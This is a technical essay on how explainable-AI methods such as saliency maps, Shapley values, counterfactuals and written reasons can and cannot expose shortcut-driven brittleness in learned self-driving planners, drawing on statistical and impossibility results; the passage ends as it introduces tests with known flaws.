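# What explainable AI can and cannot reveal about brittle behaviour in self-driving systems

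## Learned driving systems, brittleness and the main kinds of explanation

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a human driver. Over the past decade, much of this software has shifted from rules that engineers write by hand towards neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Such a network may drive well even though nobody, including its builders, can state the rule its outputs follow. The field of explainable AI addresses this problem with methods that turn part of a network's working into something a person can inspect, such as a heat map over a camera image or a sentence that gives a reason. One use of these methods in driving is to look for brittle behaviour. A driving system is brittle if it drives well in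 familiar conditions but fails after a change that should not matter, or does not respond to a change that should.

### From sensor data to a trajectory

The older design is modular. Perception software finds vehicles, people and lane markings in the data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Prediction software estimates where each road user will go next, planning software chooses a path, and control software converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanley, the car that completed a 142-mile desert race in 2005, and most of its contemporaries as modular. Engineers can test each module separately, and after a mistake they can check which module's output went wrong. The design is weak where one module relies on another's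 output. If the perception module misses a cyclist, even a good planner cannot account for the cyclist, because the scene it receives does not include them.

Engineers train an *end-to-end model* as one network, from sensor input to planned path, and judge it by the path, rather than building and testing each stage separately. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that most of these models have more structure than the name suggests. UniAD, an influential model from 2023, detects and tracks other road users, maps the road and predicts movement, but its designers organised all of these tasks around the final plan. When a jointly trained model drives well, it may be unclear which internal part is responsible, and when it drives badly, the fault can be harder to find than in a modular system. An intermediate output, such as a box around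 a pedestrian, may be correct even though the part of the network that plans the path makes little use of it.

Most recent models output a *trajectory*, the timed path that the car should follow over the next few seconds. In its simplest form, it is a list of points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each giving the car's planned position at a fixed future moment. A controller then steers the car along these points. Early networks produced steering commands directly, but a trajectory is easier to inspect because other software can check it for collisions or for leaving the road before the car moves. Here, *driving model* means any neural network that produces a trajectory, whether from raw sensor data or a ready-made description of the scene.

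Commercial systems do not always match the research designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the approach of the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger networks, but it regards a pure end-to-end design as too much of a black box. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. A weakness that researchers find in an open end-to-end model is therefore not direct evidence about a Waymo car, which uses different networks and has this additional check.

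### Learning by imitation

Most driving models learn by copying, a method with the technical name *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record human drivers and train the network to output, for each recorded moment, the path that the human took. If x is the sensor data at one moment, f(x) the model's planned list of points and p the list of points where the human's car actually went, a common form of training adjusts the network to minimise

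sum over all recorded moments of ‖f(x) − p‖²,

that is, the total squared distance between the planned and the recorded positions. Nothing in this sum refers to the human's reason for acting. Suppose that in nearly every recording of a red light there is also a car ahead with its brake lights on. A model that responds only to brake lights will then score almost as well as one that responds to the signal, and training gives little pressure towards the signal. The brake lights are a *shortcut*: a cue that went together with the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it.

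Researchers have identified several shortcuts in learned planners. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists copying the expert's previous action, relying on the car's own speed and motion, and relying on the target point that marks the route ahead. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) treats such shortcuts as inherent in imitation, since a model can mimic demonstrations successfully by relying on superficial patterns.

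Another weakness of imitation is that the recordings hold few examples of how to recover from drifting, because competent human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb. A small error therefore puts the model in a situation that was rare in training, where it is likely to make a larger one, and the errors compound. Engineers can add artificial disturbances to the data so that the model sees recoveries. In a simulator, they can also replace the human with a program that has perfect information about the scene. Guan and colleagues note that this program may act on facts that the model's cameras cannot show, so the model has to imitate actions whose causes it cannot see. It could plausibly learn a shortcut to predict those actions.

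### What a language component adds

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as a = H(F(x)). Here x includes the images, the car's speed and other motion data, and often an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is a large network trained on both images and text, and H converts F's internal result into the action a. H may write the action as text, calculate the coordinates directly, score a set of candidate trajectories and pick the best, or start from random noise and refine it step by step into a trajectory. Other designs use a slower language component to supply guidance and a faster planner to produce the trajectory.

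VLAs are attractive because their language component brings general knowledge from outside driving, can follow instructions, and produces a written explanation that people can read. But the explanation and the trajectory are separate outputs. Depending on the design, the trajectory may follow from the explanation, or both may follow from something else inside the network. Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of VLAs. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* adds that it remains unclear whether language-equipped models score better because they reason causally or because the language introduces new shortcuts, since standard driving scores cannot distinguish the two.

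### Testing against a recording and testing in motion

Those scores come from two kinds of test. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes *open-loop* testing as replaying recorded expert driving and measuring how closely the model imitates it. The test needs few resources and no simulator. But if the model plans to drift into the next lane, the recording still shows the human's car safely in its original lane, so the model never has to drive from the position its plan would have led to. In *closed-loop* testing, which usually takes place in a simulator, the model's actions change what happens next.

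Open-loop scores are a poor guide to whether a model uses what its cameras show. Li and colleagues found that removing the perception input leaves the usual scores almost unchanged on nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) takes this finding as its starting point. Most ordinary driving smoothly continues what the car was already doing, so a model can match the recording without any view of the road. *Driving on Memory* (2026) explains that NAVSIM, a newer test on real recordings, addresses this by filtering out scenes that a car could pass by holding its velocity. It also reports that a model without perception that did well on nuScenes fails on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test.

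Closed-loop testing measures driving better than open-loop testing, but simulated roads differ from real ones, the runs are expensive and the results vary from run to run. Researchers also cannot simply predict closed-loop results from open-loop ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis by Dauner and colleagues, who attributed the gap between the two to compounding errors, recorded traffic that does not react and situations absent from the training data. Even success in a closed-loop test does not show whether the model acted on the right cue.

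### Three forms of brittleness

Brittleness can be defined simply by comparing two scenes that differ in one respect. A driving system is brittle if its trajectory changes when it should not, or stays the same when it should change. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built such pairs of routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and their results include examples of both forms.

A model may react to an irrelevant change. The planner PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centreline, although the mailbox did not block its path and the swerve risked a collision with other vehicles. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions from the simulator, so faulty perception cannot be the cause.

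Conversely, a model may fail to react to a relevant change. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the models often drove on. In one run TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, correctly detected a vehicle in its way and still planned to continue at full speed. This seems to be common. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that in the large majority of end-to-end models' simulated collisions, the model had detected the threat but did not respond to it. Checking only the detections would not have revealed these failures.

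The remaining form is harder to see because the car drives correctly. PlanT 2.0 passed the simulator's standard roadworks with a perfect score of 100. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, the score fell to 0. The car still needed to avoid the obstruction, so the cones must have triggered the manoeuvre. The mailbox case fits the same explanation, as Gerstenecker and colleagues observe that it stood roughly where a cone would in a roadworks scene. The same shortcut can therefore produce correct driving on the usual route, a needless swerve on another and a crash on a third.

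These results come from a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. But the same logic applies on public roads, because a model that acts correctly by relying on a shortcut will pass every test in which the shortcut and the true reason occur together.

### Why road miles do not settle the matter

It is natural to reply that a long enough road test would bring such failures to light. How long it would have to be depends on how rare the failure is. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked this out for deaths. Human drivers in the United States caused or suffered crashes that killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose that an automated car has this same chance F of a fatal failure in every mile. The probability that it completes n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the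 true rate is no worse than F, a tester needs enough clean miles for that probability to fall to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ ln(20) / F.

Since ln(20) is about 3.0, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. This is the easiest case, in which no deaths occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, long enough for about 96 deaths to occur.

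In 2016, 275 million miles looked out of reach, but Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, put the national death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles in its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At that rate, the formula gives about 272 million miles. Waymo has driven almost that far, but this does not establish what the calculation was meant to show.

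For one thing, the miles included at least one death. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 serious crashes in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, fell into the path of another car and died. The Waymo may well have done nothing wrong, but the human rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death in the record, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

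The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which requires the same system driving in the same kind of conditions. Waymo's total combines miles from many software and hardware versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the technology on the road today may differ from the technology that drove many of those miles. This matters for neural networks because retraining can remove one shortcut and introduce another, and old miles are weak evidence about a cue that the old version did not use.

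The record is much more informative about more frequent events. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate is no higher than the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers on comparable streets. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles. On present evidence, Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver in the places where they have done most of their driving.

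An average, however, does not show where a system is weak. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, where the company has driven far less. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a Californian freeway. The state had restricted the service after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had made corrections. Six days after the November incident, the regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Nobody was hurt, and the episode hardly affects the crash statistics. The cars may have failed to detect the closure, detected it and planned through it, or lacked some cue that had marked closures in training. Finding out which requires information about the inside of the system, which hundreds of millions of miles driven elsewhere cannot provide.

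### What each kind of explanation returns

Explainable AI might fill this gap. Zablocki and colleagues argue that explanations are a fallback because nobody can list and test every situation that a driving model may encounter. They take a useful standard from earlier work, that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases led to different decisions.

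Explanation methods differ in what they produce. Suppose a driving model moves left to pass roadworks, and an engineer wants to know whether it is responding to the barrier across the lane or to the warning sign in front of the barrier.

An *attribution* method gives each part of the input a score intended to measure how much that part contributed to the output. A *saliency map* displays these scores as a heat map over the camera image, which might be bright over the sign and dark over the barrier. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, computes each feature's score by averaging its effect over combinations of the other features.

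A *counterfactual* is an altered version of the scene, paired with the trajectory the model plans for it. The engineer deletes the sign, keeps the barrier and checks whether the car still moves left. This tests the model's behaviour directly, but only for the alteration somebody thought to make, and only if the altered image still looks like a road.

A *concept* method returns a value for a human-readable category, such as "lane blocked" or "close to cyclist", that researchers have linked to a quantity inside the model. The engineer could check whether the value for "lane blocked" is high at the roadworks and whether the trajectory depends on it. Because somebody has to choose the categories beforehand, they will not include a shortcut that nobody imagined.

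Methods that look for *internal features* take their categories from the network itself. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a learned list. For each scene, it shows which features are active and how strongly. The features have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents, for example by looking at the scenes that activate it most. Researchers can also raise or lower a feature's activation and check whether the trajectory changes.

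A *written reason* is a sentence, typically from a VLA, such as "moving left because the lane ahead is closed". People can read it without training, and it is the only one of these explanations that a passenger could use at a glance.

### Faithful, plausible and general

That sentence about the closed lane would sound right to almost anyone, even if the model had responded only to the sign. An explanation is *plausible* if a person finds it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, but to measure faithfulness they have to intervene on the model or its input, or use a model whose workings they already know. Zablocki and colleagues warn that methods that explain a trained model from outside may end up optimised to persuade.

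An explanation can also be wrong about the road but faithful to the model. In the *Fail2Drive* experiments, a VLA named SimLingo met pedestrians walking along its lane and often described a car or cyclist that was not there. The text may still have described the model fairly, if the network was treating the group as a vehicle to follow. An engineer would then find it more useful than a sensible description. Only a further experiment could establish whether this was the case. Faithfulness alone is not enough either, since a full list of a network's numerical settings and operations is perfectly faithful but no person can follow it.

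Explaining one decision is also different from describing a whole model. A saliency map applies to one image and one output. Even if it correctly shows that the barrier drove the decision at these roadworks, it doesn't show what would drive the decision at the next ones, at night, with the barrier in another colour. A safety claim is usually about the whole model, for example that it does not depend on warning signs. Engineers can try to support such a claim by collecting many single explanations, but they then face the same statistical limit as in road testing. If 300 randomly chosen scenes all yield faithful explanations with no sign of the shortcut, they can be 95% confident that it operates in fewer than about 1% of scenes like those, but they have learned little about other kinds of scenes. A method that identified the mechanism itself, and showed that the same mechanism operates across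 conditions, would avoid this limit.

So a method can produce convincing and even faithful explanations and still be of little help against brittleness. An explanation helps with brittleness if an engineer can learn from it where the model will fail before the failure happens.

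## What attribution scores can prove in theory

Attribution has the most developed mathematics of these methods, so researchers can work out, without running experiments, what an engineer can conclude from a score. The scores always refer to a single number. A trajectory contains many, so the engineer must first choose one, such as how hard the car will brake over the next two seconds, and a different choice may give different scores.

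### How the two main methods calculate a score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share out what a group of players earns together. In a driving model, the inputs take the place of the players and the output takes the place of the earnings. Suppose that the model has n inputs. Let v(S) be its output when the inputs in a group S have the values they have in the scene and all the others have baseline values, for example those of an empty road. The score of input i is then

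φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The last bracket is the change in the output when input i joins the group, and the fraction before it is a weight. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the same calculation in a form that is easier to picture. Switch the inputs from their baseline values to their scene values one at a time, in a random order, and note how far the output moves when input i switches. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders. SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with an average over many recorded scenes.

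Integrated gradients suits inputs that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′, which for images could be a black picture, and move in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way they add up the gradient, which is the rate at which the output f changes as input i changes:

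IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

If a pixel is as dark in the scene as in the baseline, the factor in front of the integral is zero, and so is the pixel's score, however the model uses that pixel. With a black baseline, the fully black pixels of a tyre lying in the lane score zero even if they caused the car to swerve.

The two methods are close relatives. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) identifies integrated gradients as an application of the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to share costs and which extends Shapley's idea to continuous quantities. Both methods have two properties that matter for what follows. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the scene and the output for the baseline:

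φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

*Linearity* means that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attribution scores are the same weighted sum of their attribution scores.

Mathematicians have shown that the Shapley value is the only method with these properties and two more: inputs with interchangeable roles get equal scores, and an input that never affects the output gets zero. Similar proofs exist for integrated gradients, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the class of methods and the straight path in advance. These proofs show that the arithmetic is consistent, and people sometimes cite them as a reason to trust the scores. But a reader may still be unable to tell from the scores how the model will behave, as an example with just two inputs shows.

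### Two models with identical scores

Suppose a driving model decides whether to brake from two yes/no inputs: whether a pedestrian is in the road and whether the car ahead has its brake lights on. One version, EITHER, brakes if at least one input is yes. Another, BOTH, brakes only if both inputs are yes.

| Pedestrian | Brake lights ahead | EITHER | BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | drives on (0) | drives on (0) |
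| no | yes | brakes (1) | drives on (0) |
| yes | no | brakes (1) | drives on (0) |
| yes | yes | brakes (1) | brakes (1) |

We compare the scene containing a pedestrian and brake lights with a baseline that has neither, switching on the two inputs in each possible order. In EITHER, the first input moves the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each input therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 1/2. In BOTH, the first input adds nothing and the second moves the output from 0 to 1, so each input again averages 1/2.

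The models EITHER and BOTH have identical scores for the original scene, but if a pedestrian steps out when the car ahead is not braking, EITHER stops the car and BOTH drives on. An engineer who saw only those scores could not tell which model was in the car.

Integrated gradients has the same difficulty. If p stands for the pedestrian and b for the brake lights, smooth versions of EITHER and BOTH are p + b − pb and pb. At the point (α, α) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient with respect to p is 1 − α in EITHER and α in BOTH, and both integrate to 1/2. Averaging over recorded scenes doesn't distinguish the models if half of the recordings contain both cues and half contain neither, because each input then scores 1/4 in both models. Such recordings are plausible, since drivers brake for pedestrians, and a model trained on them could become either one.

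The Shapley calculation ran each model on an input with a pedestrian but no brake lights. The two models gave different outputs, but averaging removed this difference from the attribution scores.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They treat attribution scores as a test that an engineer uses to answer a yes/no question about how the model behaves around a given scene. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the probability of answering no when the truth is no. Someone who ignores the scores and says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. "No better than random guessing" means that the worst-case sensitivity and the worst-case specificity, each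 taken over all models that might be in the car, cannot add up to more than 1.

The theorems assume that the attribution method is complete and linear, although a weak form of linearity is enough: if the output is a sum of separate terms, one per input, each input must get the score that its term would get alone. They also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy. Finally, the question must concern the model's behaviour near the scene, and the baseline must extend beyond that neighbourhood.

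An example with one input shows why the result holds. Suppose a model's braking strength depends only on the gap to the vehicle ahead, and is 0.6 at the actual gap of 20 metres and 0.1 at the baseline gap of 60 metres. Completeness fixes the score for the gap at the difference, 0.5. One model with these two values correctly brakes harder as the gap shrinks from 20 metres to 15, while another with the same values eases off the brake. Because both get a score of 0.5, any rule that uses the score to predict whether a model will brake harder must give the same answer for both, although the true answers are opposite. Linearity extends the argument to models in which the gap is one input among many.

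Bilodeau and colleagues apply their theorems to three kinds of question. The first is how the output responds to small changes in an input. The second, known as *recourse* in fields such as lending, is whether changing something would get an applicant a better decision. The third is whether the model responds to a spurious feature, which is an input it should ignore. For the car at the roadworks, the third question is whether its path depends on the warning sign, so the theorems apply directly to the search for shortcuts.

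An input that a model ignores everywhere has a Shapley value of exactly zero, at least in the versions of SHAP that fill in missing inputs independently of the ones they keep. In those versions, a nonzero value, if calculated exactly, proves that the model responds to that input somewhere. It does not prove that the model responds to it near the scene in question, or show the direction of the response.

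The theorems do not cover every attribution method. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models that only compares scores with one another, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. The paper proves that the method is neither complete nor linear. The theorems therefore do not prove that such a method can fail, but this is not evidence that it succeeds.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 work with a machine-checked proof, establishes another limit: when inputs are correlated, no ranking of features by importance can be faithful and stable and still put every pair of inputs in order. If brake lights and pedestrians nearly always appear together, for example, training can produce two equally accurate models, one relying more on brake lights and the other on pedestrians. A faithful ranking must therefore differ between the models, which makes it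 unstable. Averaging over many trained models restores stability but leaves correlated inputs tied. Because a car runs one particular network, an engineer cannot learn from a tie which input that network uses.

### Scoring combinations and asking the model directly

One reply to these results is to score combinations of inputs as well as single inputs. For two inputs i and j, Dhamdhere and colleagues start from the quantity

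F(i and j) − F(i alone) − F(j alone) + F(neither).

For EITHER this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which indicates that the cues can replace each other. For BOTH it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, which indicates that the model needs both cues. Dhamdhere and colleagues' full method also scores each cue on its own, giving each a 1 in EITHER and a 0 in BOTH. An engineer can reconstruct every row of the table from these numbers.

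The computation needed grows quickly with the number of objects. A scene with 30 objects has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion possible groups. If the engineer scores groups no larger than pairs, the pair scores include the effects of larger groups, which can be divided among the pairs in several ways. *Faith-Shap* (2022) gives an example in which some methods produce positive or zero interaction scores and others produce negative ones for the same function.

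Approximations make larger problems manageable, but only under certain conditions. *SPEX* (2025) handles more than 1,000 features if only a few interactions matter, but it can fail if many do. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits decision trees to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees, so its accuracy depends largely on how closely the trees match the model. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate interactions only among inputs with high individual scores, which can miss the interactions an engineer is looking for. For example, a model might make an emergency stop when only one of its two sensors, camera and lidar, detects a vehicle ahead. When both detect one, the model does not stop. The scores compare this case with a baseline in which neither sensor detects a vehicle. Adding the first detection raises the output from 0 to 1,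 and adding the second lowers it back to 0. Averaged over both orders, each sensor scores zero, so neither is selected and their interaction is never calculated.

Another way to reduce the number of scores is to group the inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for scores given to groups. A score for "pedestrian and brake lights together" would be correct for both EITHER and BOTH. But it would not distinguish EITHER from BOTH, so the engineer would still have to look inside the group.

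Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of deciding exactly what you want to know and running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether the car would brake for a pedestrian if there were no brake lights ahead, an engineer can remove the brake lights from the scene and look at the output. That one extra run distinguishes EITHER from BOTH. Questions about a whole neighbourhood of scenes need more runs, but attribution can need many too. Exact Shapley values for 10 features against 20 baseline scenes take 2¹⁰ × 20 = 20,480 evaluations, and an engineer could use the same number to test the question directly. The weakness of direct testing is that its answers are narrow, so a test of brake lights doesn't show how the model responds to warning signs.

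### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Removing the brake lights and running the model again is an experiment, and experiments support conclusions that passive observation cannot. The computer scientist Judea Pearl organises this difference into three levels. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) states that data from one level cannot answer questions from a higher one.

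The lowest level, *association*, is written P(y | x) and covers questions such as how often the car brakes in recorded scenes with brake lights ahead. The next level, *intervention*, is written P(y | do(x)) and covers how often the car would brake if somebody switched those lights on and changed nothing else. The highest level, the *counterfactual*, is written P(yₓ | x′, y′) and covers whether the car, having braked on one occasion when the lights were on, would still have braked then if they had been off.

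Pearl explains that ordinary experiments cannot settle counterfactual questions, because nobody can treat a patient and then go back and leave the same patient untreated. With a neural network, engineers can rerun a past decision with one change and see what the network would have done, provided they saved the exact input and any random numbers it used. They would still need a model of traffic to work out what other road users would have done.

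A feature's effect within the network is easy to confuse with its effect on the road. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) separates the true features of an object from the values fed into the algorithm. Take a model that responds to brake lights and ignores pedestrians. If an engineer edits the pedestrian out of its input, the output stays the same, so the pedestrian has no effect within the model. On the road, the pedestrian made the driver ahead brake, and the model braked in response to the brake lights. Without the pedestrian, the car would have kept going. Both statements are true, and the one about the model reveals the shortcut. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) developed scores for the statement about the road, which include the effects a feature has by changing other features.

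An engineer can also misread a score that is correct about the model. Suppose that one sensor measures distance plus the vibration of the car, and another measures only the vibration. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The vibration reading has no statistical link to the distance, but it affects the output and gets a substantial score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, integrated gradients, counterfactual explanations and other methods for giving importance to such variables. But the score is right for an engineer who wants to know what the model uses. It would be a mistake to conclude from it that the model treats vibration as a sign of an obstacle.

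Researchers disagree about where SHAP belongs on Pearl's scale. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), a team at NVIDIA, argue in *Output Type Before Quality* that SHAP is associational, and that no amount of engineering can turn its ranked list into a chain of causes and effects. They use this classification to judge which methods can supply evidence for safety standards. Janzing and colleagues argued years earlier that an important version of SHAP is interventional. The disagreement comes from how SHAP fills in the inputs it leaves out.

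Suppose again that half of the recordings contain a pedestrian and brake lights and the other half contain neither, and that the model responds only to the lights. The *conditional* version of SHAP fills in missing inputs from recordings that match the inputs it has kept. If it keeps the pedestrian, all matching recordings have brake lights, so the average output rises from 1/2 to 1. The pedestrian ends up with a score of 1/4, although the model ignores pedestrians. The *marginal* version fills in missing inputs from all recordings, so it also runs the model on pedestrians without brake lights. Keeping the pedestrian then leaves the average output unchanged, and the pedestrian's score is zero. Janzing and colleagues show that the average output in the marginal version equals the model's expected output under Pearl's do-operator, as long as "do" refers to the values fed into the model. *Explaining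 a series of models by propagating Shapley values* also writes the marginal version with the do-operator.

Janzing and colleagues are right that "associational" is too broad a label for SHAP, because software that runs a model on altered inputs is intervening on the model. But much of the NVIDIA team's objection still holds. A Shapley value averages many interventions, and the example of EITHER and BOTH shows that nobody can recover the individual effects from the average. The scores also leave out the steps between input and action. Priyadershi and colleagues applied SHAP to a table of results from altered driving clips, not directly to the driving network. Intervening on a model fitted to that table shows what the fitted model does, and the fitted model's link to the driving network is statistical. They accept that such scores can suggest where to investigate, and the success rate they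 measured for SHAP is a separate matter from the argument about levels.

### Why more explanations do not cover unseen scenes

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine how far collecting thousands of explanations can make up for the weakness of a single one. They start with all the models an engineer considers possible. The actual model's output for one input rules out some of these, and the explanation of that output may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if ruling out those additional models restricts what the actual model could do on a random sample of other inputs.

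The usual explanations fail this test for flexible classes of model. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which sort inputs through any number of yes/no questions. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and so are the counterfactuals that practical search methods find. A method that gives up completeness, as plain gradients do, falls outside the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues but can still be uninformative.

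The result holds for any finite number of explanations. Suppose an engineer has explanations for 10,000 scenes and wants to predict the model's behaviour in 500 others. Each explanation restricts the model only in certain places, so a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy all 10,000 and still behave in any way in the other 500, from handling them all well to failing in every one. Similarly, the nonzero Shapley value discussed earlier proves that the model responds to an input somewhere, but that may be in a region so small that none of the sampled scenes fall in it.

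Random sampling still supports a claim about how often something happens, like the earlier one about 300 scenes, but only for the kind of scene sampled. Günther and colleagues ask what an engineer can rule out with certainty, and leave high-probability arguments to future work.

A feature can even score zero throughout the data and still affect the model's output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function of two inputs whose data points lie on a ring. The SHAP value of one input is zero at every point of the ring, although the output clearly depends on it there. This happens because SHAP also evaluates the function away from the ring, where its values can cancel the effect. The model that stops when its sensors disagree is a simpler case of hidden dependence. If the camera and lidar agree in every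 recording, both detecting a vehicle in half of them and a clear road in the other half, both sensors score zero in every recorded scene, yet the car makes an emergency stop in fog that blinds only the camera.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove one of the few theorems that allow an engineer to infer from attribution scores that a model does not depend on an input. They shuffle each input separately across the recordings, so that the data include every combination of recorded values. If an input's SHAP value is zero for all of these combinations, the model does not depend on that input anywhere among them. In the sensor example, shuffling produces a scene in which only the lidar detects a vehicle, and both sensors then score 1/2. If the average score over the shuffled data is small but not zero, removing the input has a correspondingly small effect on average.

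The guarantee is easier to use for a model that receives a list of objects than for one that receives camera images, because shuffling pixels produces noise. It also covers only combinations of values that somebody recorded, so if no recording contains snow, it doesn't cover snow. An input with a small average effect can still have a large effect in a few rare scenes, which may be the dangerous ones.

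Knowledge about the model itself can fill some of the gap. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP becomes informative for trees with a known maximum depth, because a tree of depth K can produce at most 2ᴷ different outputs. Limits on how fast the output can change have a similar effect. If an engineer knows that braking strength changes by at most 0.1 per metre of gap, a strength of 0.8 at 20 metres guarantees at least 0.5 anywhere from 17 to 23 metres, with everything else unchanged. A counterfactual is also informative if it is provably the smallest change that alters the decision, because no smaller change can then alter it. Ordinary search methods don't provide that proof.

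Outsiders are in a weaker position than engineers. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who receives a provider's decisions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent. When the model takes many input features, the auditor may need a very large number of queries to detect made-up explanations. A regulator that received a saliency map with every decision a driving model made would face this problem, unless it could run the model itself.

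### From theorems to trained networks

All these results concern what is possible within a class of models. They prove that a badly behaved model can have reassuring scores, but not how often training produces one. Real networks are not arbitrary functions, and training may tend to produce ones where a high score and a strong local effect go together, so Bilodeau and colleagues add an average-case result and experiments. The theorems of Günther and colleagues cover data in tables, so a planner that reads a list of objects is closer to their setting than one that reads camera images.

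Günther and colleagues also say that explanations can be useful for finding bugs, even if they are uninformative in the mathematical sense. An engineer who sees a high score on a warning sign has a reason to remove the sign and run the model again, and a wrong hint wastes only the time the test takes. A safety argument, by contrast, would have to infer from a low score that the model does not depend on the sign. The theorems show that this inference is invalid without a further premise, such as a proven limit on the model's complexity or scores over every relevant combination of inputs. Better estimates of the same scores would not make it valid, since the theorems already assume exact ones. To measure how often the scores mislead in practice, researchers need models whose flaws they know beforehand.

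## Tests in which the flaw or the cause is already known

To test an explanation method, researchers can train a model on data with a deliberate flaw, so that it learns a shortcut they chose. They can also disturb the input of a finished model, for example by brightening the camera images, so that they know what caused any change in the trajectory. Or they can let a simulated car drive until it leaves the road, and then examine the seconds before. In each case, they check whether the explanation points to what they already know.

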